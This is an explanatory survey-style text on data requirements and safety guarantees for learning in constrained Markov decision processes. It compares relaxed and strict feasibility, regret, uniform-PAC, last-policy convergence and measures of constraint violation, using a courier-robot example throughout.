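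ε is additive and has the same units as the reward. An ε of 0.5 is 7% of the courier's best safe reward with one delivery, and 0.7% with ten. Most theorems assume that each step's reward is between 0 and 1. The courier's rewards go up to 10, so its owner must divide them by 10 to apply such a theorem, and ε becomes 0.05. The data needed usually grows as 1/ε², so that factor is 400 rather than 4.

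The relaxed guarantee needs even more careful reading because it uses one ε for two quantities with different units. Allowing 0.5 extra collisions per delivery would let the courier always take the shortcut. Allowing 0.05 would still let it take the shortcut on three-quarters of its trips.

Whoever runs the algorithm chooses ε. The algorithms of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues take ε and δ as inputs, and the one that samples from a generative model uses them to calculate how many samples to draw. For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and one constraint, with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, their formula gives about 32 billion samples. Halving ε raises this to about 129 billion. These totals are sufficient even in the worst case, and the formula's constants are generous, so a real problem may need far fewer samples. Increasing the number of constraints from one to ten raises the total by only 11%.

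### Regret and uniform-PAC

Some learners run indefinitely without returning a final policy. For these, *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) defines (ε, δ)-PAC by the number of episodes in which the learner's policy is more than ε worse than optimal. With probability at least 1 − δ, that number must stay below a fixed bound, however long the learner runs.

Regret adds up the losses instead. If π_k is the policy in episode k, then

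Regret(K) = Σ [V_r(π\*) − V_r(π_k)], summed over k = 1, …, K.

A learner can be epsilon-optimal in every episode and still have high regret. Suppose a courier settles on taking the shortcut 45.8% of the time and earns 6.75 per episode, 0.25 less than the optimum. The courier is 0.5-optimal in every episode, but its regret grows in proportion to K. Many PAC algorithms behave like this because they stop learning once they reach their target.

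Suppose another courier runs the best safe policy except in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it takes the street and loses 3. Its regret is at most 3√K, and its average loss shrinks towards zero, but it never stops making mistakes that lose 3. Dann and colleagues give a medical example in which an algorithm with the best possible regret bound could still give infinitely many patients the worst treatment.

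They propose a stronger criterion, uniform-PAC. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes larger than ε stays below a polynomial in 1/ε for every ε > 0 at once. The first courier fails this at ε = 0.1 and the second at ε = 1. A learner that meets the criterion converges to an optimal policy.

Standard algorithms often fail it because they explore by adding a bonus of roughly √(log K / n) to the estimated value of an action they have tried n times. The bonus for an action the algorithm has stopped trying grows with K, so the algorithm keeps returning to every bad action. Dann and colleagues use a bonus of roughly √(log log n / n), which depends only on how often the algorithm has tried that action, so it can stop trying a bad action permanently.

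The algorithm may also abandon a good policy, with probability at most δ, and then lose reward forever. Dann and colleagues prove that some such risk is unavoidable, because no algorithm can, on every problem, both make finitely many mistakes at a small ε with high probability and have an expected regret that grows more slowly than K. The regret bound that follows from uniform-PAC therefore holds with high probability, not on average over all runs.

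*A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) extends the criterion to CMDPs by counting reward shortfalls and constraint violations that each exceed ε. Counting shortfalls alone would miss the courier that always takes the shortcut, since its shortfall is −3. In ordinary regret, that −3 would also cancel a loss elsewhere. The paper's algorithm was the first to meet the criterion while learning in an unknown CMDP, though it may still violate the constraint while it explores.

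### From regret to a number of episodes

A regret bound also tells an owner how long to train, provided that the learner returns a mixture policy. Let π̄ pick one of the K executed policies at random, with equal probability, at the start of each episode. Its expected reward is the average of theirs, so

V_r(π\*) − V_r(π̄) = Regret(K) / K.

If the regret is at most C√K, the right-hand side is at most C/√K. This is no larger than ε when

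K ≥ C² / ε².

With C = 20 and ε = 0.5, that is 400/0.25 = 1,600 episodes. If the regret bound holds with probability 1 − δ, so does the result. Dividing by K also bounds the cost. If the total excess over d is at most C√K, the mixture's cost exceeds d by at most C/√K.

Liu and colleagues obtain their sample sizes this way. For S states, A actions and H steps, their regret bound over K episodes is about √(SAH³K), so they need about SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. This number matches the lower bound for ordinary MDPs, at least when the returned policy may exceed d slightly.

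The number of episodes needed depends heavily on how fast regret grows. If the bound were 20·K^(4/5) instead of 20√K, the owner would need (20/0.5)⁵ episodes, or about 102 million.

A PAC guarantee translates into only a weak regret guarantee. Suppose a learner spends about 1/ε² episodes finding an ε-optimal policy and then runs it. Its regret over K episodes is roughly 1/ε² + εK, which is about K^(2/3) for the best choice of ε. Over a million episodes, that is about 10,000, whereas √K regret would be about 1,000. Dann and colleagues prove that a 1/ε² PAC bound can't guarantee a better rate than K^(2/3).

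### What it means to run a mixture

After 1,600 training episodes, the owner has to store up to 1,600 policies and have the robot draw a new one before every episode. If the owner instead draws a single policy from the earlier mixture of 100, in which 52 always took the shortcut, and installs it permanently, there is a 52% chance that the robot's expected cost will be 0.2. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object to mixtures because of this risk and the memory they take up.

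The owner can turn a mixture into a single randomised policy with the same V_r and V_c by averaging the visit frequencies of all the policies and then dividing as in the linear program. For the ten-delivery courier, this replaces one coin toss per episode with a toss before each delivery, which makes episodes with many collisions rarer. But the visit frequencies depend on the unknown transition probabilities, and the method needs an entry for every state and step.

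Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* that averaging the policies' parameters is easier but doesn't preserve the guarantee. Suppose the courier stores each policy as a number θ and takes the shortcut with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A mixture of three policies with probabilities 0.99, 0.25 and 0.25 has an expected cost of 0.099, which is safe. Averaging their θs gives a policy that takes the shortcut 69% of the time, with an expected cost of 0.138.

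Zhou, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs*, recover a single policy without estimating all the transition probabilities. An optimal policy needs little randomising, so their algorithm can discard unnecessary actions, leaving only a few deterministic policies. It then learns how often to use each one, estimates the visit frequencies, and combines them into one policy. The shortfall in reward shrinks as 1/√K, but their proof covers only problems they call well separated.

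### Why the last policy is harder

Most people would rather deploy the policy they have when training ends. A regret bound limits only the total regret over training, so that policy can be bad even when the total is small. In algorithms that adjust a Lagrange multiplier λ, the policies may keep alternating, as the courier's did, so the final one depends on when the owner stops training. Lu and colleagues show a standard algorithm oscillating on a problem with two actions and one constraint.

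The usual remedy is to reward randomness. The learner adds τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are, to the objective. The courier's best response to λ is then to take the shortcut with probability

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(6 − 0.2λ)/τ)).

With τ = 1, x falls from 55% at λ = 29 to 45% at λ = 31. Without the bonus, it would fall from 100% to 0%. The bonus lets the algorithm settle on a policy in between.

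Tran and colleagues, like Kitamura and colleagues, also add a penalty on large values of λ, with the same weight τ. The updates then converge, but to a slightly wrong answer whose expected cost is d + τλ. For the courier, λ is about 30, so even τ = 0.001 gives an expected cost of 0.13. A smaller τ reduces this error but brings back the jumps. At τ = 0.001, x goes from 55% to 45% as λ moves from 29.999 to 30.001, so the algorithm has to take very small steps.

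Because of this trade-off, the guarantees require many episodes. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proved that the last policy converges but did not address exploring an unknown environment. For learners that explore, Tran and colleagues list bounds from 2024 that grow as 1/ε¹⁴ and 1/ε⁷, and two from 2026, including their own, that grow as 1/ε⁶. Halving ε multiplies the number of episodes by 64 under the best of these bounds, and by 4 for a mixture.

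It isn't clear that a guarantee for the last policy requires such a slow rate. The known lower bound is 1/ε², and Kitamura and colleagues say they don't know whether their slow rate comes from the algorithm or from the proof. Without exploration, Lu and colleagues reduce the number of policy updates to about 1/ε^3.5 with a simple algorithm, and to about 1/ε² if the algorithm nearly solves an ordinary MDP before each change to λ.

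## Why a returned policy with zero violation needs more data

The guarantee for a returned policy π̂ has a relaxed and a strict form. Both require a reward within ε of that of the best feasible policy π\*, and they differ only in the cost they allow:

- Relaxed feasibility: V_c(π̂) ≤ d + ε.
- Strict feasibility: V_c(π̂) ≤ d.

Many papers call strict feasibility "zero violation". This doesn't mean zero collisions. A courier robot with d = 0.1 has zero violation even if it collides on one delivery in ten, on average.

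Vaswani and colleagues proved that relaxed feasibility, which allows a violation of up to ε, needs about as much data as an ordinary MDP with no constraint. They also proved that strict feasibility, which allows no violation, can need far more data whatever algorithm the learner uses, even though the two conditions look almost the same when ε is small.

### Planning for less than the threshold

Suppose the one-delivery courier has tried the shortcut many times in a simulator and estimates the collision risk as 0.19 instead of the true 0.20. It chooses the largest probability x that satisfies 0.19x ≤ 0.1, which is 0.526, and expects a reward of 7.16. The true cost of this policy is 0.2 × 0.526 = 0.105. The policy meets the relaxed condition if the owner tolerates an excess of about 0.005, but it fails the strict condition.

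More data alone would not reliably keep the robot within the cost threshold d. The best safe policy uses the whole cost budget, so even a slight underestimate of the risk puts the robot over d, and about half of estimates are too low. With more trials, the robot exceeds d by less, but not much less often. A learner that must not exceed d therefore has to plan with a threshold below d.

If the robot plans for a cost of 0.09, it takes the shortcut with probability 0.09/0.19 = 0.474. Its true cost is then 0.095, which is safe, and its reward is 6.84 instead of the best possible 7.

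A margin of Δ is large enough if the estimated risk is within Δ of the true risk. Because the robot takes the shortcut at most once, the estimated cost of every policy is then also within Δ of its true cost. Planning for an estimated cost of at most d − Δ therefore keeps the true cost at or below d.

The reward lost to the margin depends on the Lagrange multiplier, the reward gained per unit of extra permitted cost, which is 30 for the courier. With an exactly correct model, a robot that plans for a cost of 0.09 takes the shortcut 45% of the time (x = 0.45) and earns 6.7, a loss of 30 × 0.01 = 0.3. If it overestimates the shortcut's risk as 0.21, it takes the shortcut 42.9% of the time and earns 6.57, because it loses reward to both the margin and the overestimate.

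Vaswani and colleagues bound the sum of the two losses by 2λΔ, where λ is the multiplier in the estimated model. The true cost of π\* is at most d, so its estimated cost is at most d + Δ, and the learner would have considered π\* if it had planned for d + Δ. It planned for d − Δ instead, which is 2Δ lower, and lowering a threshold by 2Δ loses at most 2λΔ. For the courier that overestimates the risk, λ is 28.6 and the bound is 0.57, compared with an actual loss of 0.43.

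This loss can be large when the Slater constant ζ, the gap between d and the lowest cost any policy can achieve, is small. Suppose the shortcut's risk were 0.02 and the owner set d to 0.01. The best policy would still take the shortcut half the time and earn 7, but ζ would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 and the multiplier would rise from 30 to 300. A margin of 0.001 would reduce earnings by 0.3, and a margin of 0.01 would rule out the shortcut entirely.

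Lu and Yi's bound for chance constraints has no multiplier because their comparison policy already satisfies the constraint with a margin. With deterministic policies like theirs, requiring even a tiny margin can greatly reduce the reward. For example, a courier that never randomises can always take the shortcut and earn 10 when d = 0.2, but has to stay on the street and earn 4 when d = 0.199.

### The algorithm

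Vaswani and colleagues use one algorithm for both kinds of feasibility and change only its settings. The algorithm works with discounted totals and draws its samples from a generative model. The learner knows the rewards and costs, which lie between 0 and 1 per step. Only the transition probabilities are unknown.

1. For every state and action, draw N samples of the next state. Use the observed frequencies as estimated transition probabilities, which gives an estimated CMDP.
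2. Add a tiny random amount to each reward.
3. Replace the threshold d by d + 3ε/8 for relaxed feasibility, or by d − Δ for strict feasibility.
4. Starting from λ = 0, alternate for T rounds between solving the ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, using the estimated probabilities, and adjusting λ as in a known CMDP, but against the new threshold. Keep λ between 0 and a fixed maximum, and round it to a grid.
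5. Return the mixture of the T policies.

The size of the shift in step 3 comes from adding up two errors. In the relaxed case, the learner plans for d + 3ε/8. Stopping after T rounds may leave the mixture's cost in the estimated model up to ε/4 above that, and the model may underestimate the true cost by up to 3ε/8, so the cost is at most d + ε. In the strict case, stopping early adds at most Δ/5 and the model error at most 4Δ/5. These add up to the full margin, so the cost is at most d.

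The estimated cost of π\* is at most d + 3ε/8, so the learner can still choose π\* under the relaxed shift. The threshold therefore causes no loss of reward, and the amount of data the learner needs does not depend on λ or ζ.

Like Lu and Yi's method, this algorithm evaluates policies on the same data it used to choose them. One remedy is to estimate all S²A transition probabilities so precisely that the model is accurate for every policy at once. The best earlier bound for this type of algorithm did grow as S²A. Vaswani and colleagues use a less obvious trick in steps 2 and 4 to reduce this to SA, which is smaller by a factor of 1,000 when there are 1,000 states.

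They do so by limiting how much the chosen policies can depend on the data. Because λ stays on a grid, the algorithm can encounter only a finite number of ordinary MDPs. The random additions to the reward make it very likely that each of these MDPs has a single best action in every state, with a gap between it and the second best. Small changes in the samples for one state and action then leave the best policy unchanged, so the proof can treat that policy as chosen from a small set that was fixed independently of those samples.

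However, the proof covers only this way of solving the estimated CMDP. A linear program could solve the same estimated problem exactly, but for an arbitrary solver Vaswani and colleagues prove only the S²A bound in the relaxed case. The number of rounds is also large, growing as 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε⁴) for relaxed feasibility and as 1/((1 − γ)⁶ζ⁴ε²) for strict feasibility. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and ζ = 10, both expressions equal 100 million, before constant factors. The rounds need no new data, but each one requires solving an ordinary MDP.

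For strict feasibility, the algorithm also needs the value of ζ to set the margin. If ζ is unknown, the learner can estimate it to within a factor of 2 with about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) extra samples. Up to constants and logarithms, this number is never more than the main part of the learning requires.

### How much data each guarantee needs

With N samples for every state and action, the error in an estimated total is roughly

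1 / √((1 − γ)³N).

For relaxed feasibility this error has to be about ε, so N has to be about 1/((1 − γ)³ε²).

For strict feasibility, the error in the cost has to be as small as the margin, and the margin has to be small enough that 2λΔ doesn't use up ε. Total reward can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), so λ can be as large as about 1/((1 − γ)ζ). The margin must then be about (1 − γ)ζε. (The proof uses one fortieth of this, while the statement of the theorem has one twentieth.) Putting (1 − γ)ζε in place of ε in the formula for N gives the strict bound. Over all states and actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the totals are:

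- Relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)
- Strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

The relaxed formula matches the known lower bound for ordinary MDPs. The strict formula is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ζ)². At γ = 0.99 the total cost can be as high as 100, so ζ = 10 means that the safest policy stays below the cost limit by a tenth of the full range, and the factor is 100. With 10 states, 4 actions and ε = 1, the relaxed formula gives 40 million samples and the strict one gives 4 billion. At ζ = 1, the strict formula gives 400 billion.

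Since costs can't be negative, ζ can never be larger than d, so a low threshold always means a small ζ. If d allows an average cost of 0.001 per step, the factor is at least a million. However, the relaxed guarantee needs less data partly because it is so weak at such a low threshold. With γ = 0.99, an ε of 1 permits an excess of 0.01 per step, which is ten times the allowed average.

The constants widen the gap further. They are 64 in the relaxed formula and 160,000 in the strict one, apart from a factor that is nearly the same in both. Part of this difference is unnecessary, because the strict proof uses more accurate estimates than its argument needs.

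These are also worst-case figures, and a particular problem may be much easier. Suppose the one-delivery courier must come within 0.5 of the best reward, a tolerance that becomes 0.05 when its owner divides all rewards by 10. For relaxed feasibility, it can plan for a cost of 0.125 and estimate the collision risk to within 0.025. By Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05, that takes about 2,950 trial trips. For strict feasibility, both the margin and the accuracy must be about 0.0083, which takes about 26,600 trips, or nine times as many. The general formula gives a factor of 100 because it uses the largest multiplier that ζ allows, which is 10 on this scale, whereas the courier's multiplier is 3.

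Such formulas are easy to misread when papers use different scales. An earlier strict bound by Qinbo Bai and colleagues, SA/((1 − γ)²ε²ζ²), is worse than the one above, although it looks much better. They multiply all totals by 1 − γ to keep them between 0 and 1, which makes their ε and ζ smaller by the same factor. On the scale used here, as Vaswani and colleagues point out, the bound has (1 − γ)⁶ in the denominator.

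### Why a better algorithm would not help

Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. They explain the idea with two options. Option 1 has a reward of R = 1/(1 − γ) and a cost of d + ζ. Option 2 has no reward and a cost of d − ζ. The best safe policy chooses each half the time and earns R/2.

Suppose a learner overestimates the cost of option 2 by a small amount e and gets everything else right. To stay within the threshold, it has to choose option 2 with probability ζ/(2ζ − e), which is about 1/2 + e/(4ζ), and so it loses about Re/(4ζ) in reward. To keep this loss below ε, e can be at most about 4(1 − γ)ζε, so the cost estimate has to be much more accurate than ε.

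The courier's choice has the same form, since the shortcut's expected cost is 0.1 above d and the street's is 0.1 below it. If the robot estimates the street's collision risk at 0.01 when it is zero, it takes the street 52.6% of the time and loses 0.16 in expected reward. The approximate formula, with the reward difference of 6 in place of R, gives a loss of 0.15.

The argument so far covers only one natural method, but every method is sensitive to small errors in the same way. Suppose the shortcut's risk is 0.20 in one possible world and 0.21 in another. In the second world, a safe robot can take the shortcut at most 47.6% of the time. If the robot can't tell from the data which world it is in, it can't exceed that rate in either, so it earns at most 6.86 in the first world, where it could have earned 7. A learner that guarantees strict feasibility and a loss of at most 0.1 must therefore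 be able to tell 0.20 from 0.21. With a 5% chance of error in each direction, that takes about 17,600 trips.

A learner with a relaxed guarantee can skip this test. It can take the shortcut half the time in both worlds and earn 7, though it exceeds the limit by 0.005 in the second. A learner without a constraint needs the test even less, since the reward doesn't depend on the risk.

The formal proof extends this to S states and A actions. From a fixed start, the learner can follow a branching path to any of about S states, each with A actions that let it stay there with some probability. In one version of the problem, all these actions are equally good. In each of the other versions, one action in one state has a slightly higher probability of staying. This difference alone changes the reward by far less than ε, but the constraint makes it change the best safe reward by about ε, so a strict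 learner has to find out which version it faces. It must check about SA candidates to an accuracy of (1 − γ)ζε, which gives the strict formula above. The theorem applies when the discount factor is close to 1 and ε and δ are small enough.

### Learning from real episodes

A learner that has no simulator can't choose which state to sample. It has to run a policy and take what comes. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues showed that this makes little difference to the amount of data. Besides the relaxed bound of SAH³/ε² episodes, they prove a strict bound of

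SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²)

episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The strict bound is larger by a factor of (H/ζ)². For the ten-delivery courier, H = 10 and ζ = 1, so the factor is 100, the same as with one delivery.

No online learner can need substantially less data on the hardest problems than the lower bound for learning with a simulator. Because a simulator can imitate real episodes, an online algorithm that needed less data would violate that bound when run inside a simulator.

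Liu and colleagues' algorithm solves an estimated CMDP by alternating between policies and λ, as before, but it has to gather its own data. To make it explore, they add a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions and subtract a bonus from their estimated cost. The algorithm updates its transition estimates only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, and then uses only the data since the last update. This keeps the number of different models small enough for the proof to avoid the S² problem. The planning threshold is d + ε/2 for relaxed feasibility and d − ζε/(2H) for strict feasibility.

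Subtracting a bonus from the cost is a good way to learn about risky actions, but it also makes the learner more likely to exceed the threshold early on. The theorems allow this. They bound the total violation over K episodes, defined as

max(0, Σ [V_c(π_k) − d]), summed over k = 1, …, K,

where π_k is the policy in episode k. An episode with a cost below d contributes a negative number, so safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones.

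Suppose the one-delivery courier always takes the shortcut for 100 episodes, with twice the permitted collisions. It then runs a policy with an expected cost of 0.09 for 1,000 episodes. The first phase adds 100 × 0.1 = 10 to the sum and the second subtracts 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, so the total violation is zero. The strict theorem works in much the same way, because the excess from learning grows roughly as √K while the margin contributes −Δ in every episode, so over enough episodes the margin cancels the excess.

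With high probability, this net total stays within a limit. In the relaxed case, the net total may grow in proportion to K, as long as the average excess is at most ε. Neither result guarantees that any particular training policy is safe, and the learner may have had many unsafe episodes by the time the total reaches zero.

The returned policy has the same weakness because it is a mixture of all the policies the learner ran. In the example, the mixture's expected cost is exactly 0.1, so its violation is zero. But the robot draws a policy from the mixture before each delivery, and on average one draw in eleven gives the policy that always takes the shortcut.

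In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner first runs a fixed number of episodes to estimate costs. Its policies may be unsafe during this time, and the owner has to accept this risk. After this phase, with probability at least 1 − δ overall, every policy it runs is safe, and so is the one it returns. The total violation then has a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the run, even if later safe episodes don't cancel earlier unsafe ones.

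### Large state spaces, long-run averages and several limits

Three papers from 2025 extend the simulator results. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Problem | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, one limit | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| Discounted, k features | k²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | k²/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ζ²) |
| Long-run average | SA(B + W)/ε² | SA(B + W)/(ε²ζ²) |
| Discounted, m limits | mSA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | m³SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |

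The second row is for problems with too many states to sample one by one. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, describe each state-action pair by k known numbers, called features, and assume that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in them. The learner then samples only about k well-chosen pairs, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of states. With 50 features, the k² factor in the bound is 2,500, even if there are millions of states. Their relaxed bound is within a factor of 1/(1 − γ) of the lower bound for ordinary linear MDPs, and they conjecture that only the dependence on 1/(1 − γ) is loose. The guarantee no longer applies if the features describe the problem badly.

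The method accepts any solver for ordinary MDPs that has a known error bound, and one theorem shows the owner's two options. Let f be the larger of the solver's error and the error in evaluating a policy. With a loosened threshold, the returned mixture is within 4f of the best safe reward and exceeds d by at most 6f. With a tightened threshold, it doesn't exceed d, but its reward may fall short by up to 16f/((1 − γ)ζ). At γ = 0.99, ζ = 10 and f = 0.01, loosening the threshold gives a shortfall of at most 0.04 and an excess of at most 0.06, while tightening it gives a shortfall of at most 1.6 and no excess.

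The third row is for systems that run forever and count every step equally. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) measures reward, cost and ζ per step. B limits the expected time until the system settles into the states it will keep revisiting, and W limits how much the starting state can matter beyond the long-run average. Strict feasibility needs 1/ζ² times as much data. This is the same factor as before, since (1 − γ)ζ and ζ/H are also slack per step. For a slack of 0.1 per step, the factor is 100 in all three settings.

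Their upper bounds depend on an extra assumption about how much totals vary, and the learner must know limits on B and W in advance. Their lower bound is also less complete, because the part with W applies to any learner but the part with B applies only to learners that sample every state and action equally often.

Strict feasibility is also a weaker guarantee for a system that never restarts, because the system draws one policy from the returned mixture and keeps it permanently. The mixture can have zero violation even if the policy that a particular robot draws exceeds the threshold for as long as it runs.

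Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, consider m separate limits, such as one on collisions and one on late deliveries. With ten limits instead of one, the relaxed bound is 10 times as large, and the strict bound, which grows with m³, is 1,000 times as large. Buckley and colleagues trace the m³ to their grid, which needs a point for every combination of values of the m multipliers. They suspect that it is too pessimistic, because the older bound by Bai and colleagues grows only in proportion to m.

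How the limits interact may matter more than how many there are. With several limits, ζ is the largest slack that a single policy can have on all of them. Suppose deliveries by the street are late half the time, deliveries by the shortcut are never late, and the owner allows at most 30% late deliveries. The largest possible slack is 0.1 on the collision limit, from always taking the street, and 0.3 on the lateness limit, from always taking the shortcut, but no policy achieves both. The best compromise takes the shortcut 43% of the time and has a slack of only 0.014 on each limit. Adding the lateness limit therefore raises 1/ζ² from 100 to 4,900.

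## Safe in every training episode or safe on average

A learner without a simulator tries out its policies in the real world, so its owner also needs to know how unsafe the policies before the final one may be. Papers use "safety during learning" for several different guarantees. To compare them, write

e_k = V_c(π_k) − d

for the excess cost of the policy in episode k, which is negative when the policy stays below the threshold. The usual guarantees each hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are:

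- The net total grows slowly: Σ e_k ≤ C√K.
- The net total never passes a constant: Σ e_k ≤ C, however large K is.
- The sum of excesses grows slowly: Σ max(0, e_k) ≤ C√K.
- Every policy is safe: V_c(π_k) ≤ d for all k at once.

The fourth guarantee implies the other three, but the second and third do not imply each other. The table shows why by comparing four couriers after 10,000 episodes, with ten deliveries per episode and d = 1.

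| Courier | Net total | Sum of excesses | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five shortcuts in every episode | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All street and all shortcut, alternating | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| All shortcut for 100 episodes, then five shortcuts | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected cost of 1 + 1/(2√k) in episode k | 99 | 99 | 10,000 |

The alternating courier has expected costs of 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. Its net total never rises above zero, but in half its episodes it runs a policy whose expected cost is twice the threshold. For the courier in the last row, the sum of excesses grows only as √K, but the net total is not bounded by any constant.

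The names of these guarantees are easy to confuse. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines "bounded violation" as a constant limit on max(0, Σ e_k). This differs from the sum of excesses only in where the maximum is taken, but the alternating courier satisfies it. In a separate paper, Zhou and colleagues use "zero constraint violation" for a net total averaged over all possible runs. Their comparison table lists 0 both for their own algorithm and for one from the 2021 paper, even though the 2021 algorithm keeps every policy safe.

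A constant limit can also be large. Liu and colleagues' 2021 bound allows violations during an initial period of about H⁴S³A/ζ² episodes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With S = 10 states, A = 4 actions, H = 10 steps and ζ = 1, that is 40 million episodes.

### Error cancellation

Efroni and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a net total allows "error cancellations", in which safe episodes offset unsafe ones. High and low rewards offset each other in the same way. The alternating courier earns 40 in one episode and 100 in the next, which averages to the best safe reward of 70, so its regret never exceeds 30. It scores almost perfectly on both net measures, although it never runs an optimal policy.

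They analysed four algorithms. Two solve a linear program before every episode, and they proved that the sum of excesses for these grows only as √K. The other two adjust a Lagrange multiplier λ, and they could bound only the net total. They thought this reflected how such methods behave, not a weakness in the proof, and left open whether any multiplier method could do better. The question matters in practice because linear programs get large, and most deep-learning algorithms for CMDPs adjust a multiplier instead. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, the smaller of their two programs has about 100,000 unknowns and the larger about 100 million.

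Later papers argue that cancellation is unacceptable in safety problems. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a self-driving car cannot make up for earlier crashes by being overly safe later. This is also an objection to limiting expected cost at all. Over 100 episodes, the alternating courier has an expected 100 collisions, and so does a courier that takes five shortcuts in every episode, and neither can undo a collision by driving carefully the next day.

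*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives more convincing examples, including power grids, where repeated violations wear out equipment, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. In cases like these, two units of cost in one episode can be much worse than one unit in each of two episodes.

### Does a coin toss make it safe?

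Suppose the courier instead tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between all street and all shortcut. This mixture policy has an expected cost of exactly 1, so it is feasible and its sum of excesses is zero. But in the long run it has as many collisions as the alternating courier, and as many days with four or more. The only formal difference is that the coin toss is part of a single policy, whereas the alternation comes from the learner switching between two policies.

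Once the owner has seen the coin land on "shortcut", the expected cost of the day is 2. But judging policies by their expected cost after the toss would rule out most randomised policies. Zhou and colleagues prove that any policy that randomises as it goes has the same visit frequencies as one that draws a deterministic policy at the start of the episode. A courier that tosses a coin before each delivery could therefore toss all ten coins in the morning. On 37.7% of mornings, more than five would land on "shortcut", and the expected cost of that day's plan would be above 1. With one delivery per episode and d = 0.1, judging the courier after the toss would forbid the shortcut completely and reduce the courier's reward from 7 to 4.

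So the verdict on the policy should stand, because V_c(π) is an average taken before any coin is tossed. But an owner who learns from the toss that the day's run has an expected cost of 2 might reasonably cancel it, if that is still possible. If the owner always cancelled such runs, the robot would no longer be running the mixture and would lose the reward that the mixture was meant to earn.

Tossing a coin and alternating also differ in fairness if each episode serves a different customer. With the coin, all customers face the same risk before the toss, whereas alternation exposes every second customer to twice the permitted average, and anyone who knows the schedule can tell which ones. An owner who dislikes the coin toss because it concentrates collisions on certain days needs a chance constraint.

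The sum of excesses therefore depends on what a paper counts as a policy. Suppose a learner draws one of its old policies at random. The excess may be zero if the paper counts the draw as part of π_k, but large if it records the policy that was drawn, even though the collisions are the same.

### Why the multiplier swings

Even with a known model, the courier's policies alternated forever as λ moved up and down, because λ responds to accumulated excess. It keeps rising while the cost is above d, so it peaks just as the cost comes down to d, and it then pushes the cost further down.

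Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a partial answer to the open question. Their learner replaces the linear charge for cost with a squared one, and in each round maximises

V_r(π) − max(0, λ + η(V_c(π) − d))² / (2η),

where η is a step size. It then sets λ to max(0, λ + η(V_c(π) − d)). With a linear charge, the ten-delivery courier's best response is all street or all shortcut, except at λ = 30. With the squared charge, each extra shortcut is more expensive than the last, so the best response can lie in between. Starting from λ = 0 with η = 60 and a known model, the courier takes 7.5 shortcuts on average in the first round. Its expected cost is 1.5, so λ becomes 30, and in the second round the courier takes exactly 5.

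In an unknown environment, the sum of excesses provably grows as √K, provided the learner starts with a policy known to be strictly safe and knows how much slack that policy has. Each round also takes more computation, because the squared penalty requires the learner to solve a series of MDPs instead of one.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, removed the need for a known safe policy and kept each round cheap. They used the regularisation already described for last-policy guarantees: a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy and a penalty of the same weight on large λ. The update for λ becomes

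λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(V_c(π) − d),

with λ kept between 0 and a fixed maximum. The factor 1 − ητ makes λ gradually forget old excesses, and the entropy bonus similarly pulls the policy back from extremes. Together they act like friction on a pendulum.

A larger τ shrinks the swings faster but also increases the error in the resting point. For the ten-delivery courier with a known model and very small steps, τ = 0.01 makes each swing near the resting point about 19% smaller than the last, but the expected cost settles at 1.3. With τ = 0.001, each swing is only about 2% smaller, but the cost settles at 1.03. With τ = 0, the swings never die out.

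To balance these effects while also learning the environment, they let τ shrink as K^(−1/7). They proved that the sum of excesses and the sum of reward shortfalls each grow at most as K^0.93. This was the first such result for a method that updates the policy and λ together in small steps that need little computation. But the bound is very weak. With a constant factor of 1, it would guarantee an average excess below 0.1 only after about 10¹⁴ episodes, compared with 100 for a √K bound.

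In simulations with five states, five actions and five steps, the standard algorithm kept violating the constraint while the regularised one stabilised. This supports the explanation of the swings but is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the simulations used hand-tuned settings. With the settings from the proof, the benefit took many episodes to appear.

### Better bounds since 2024

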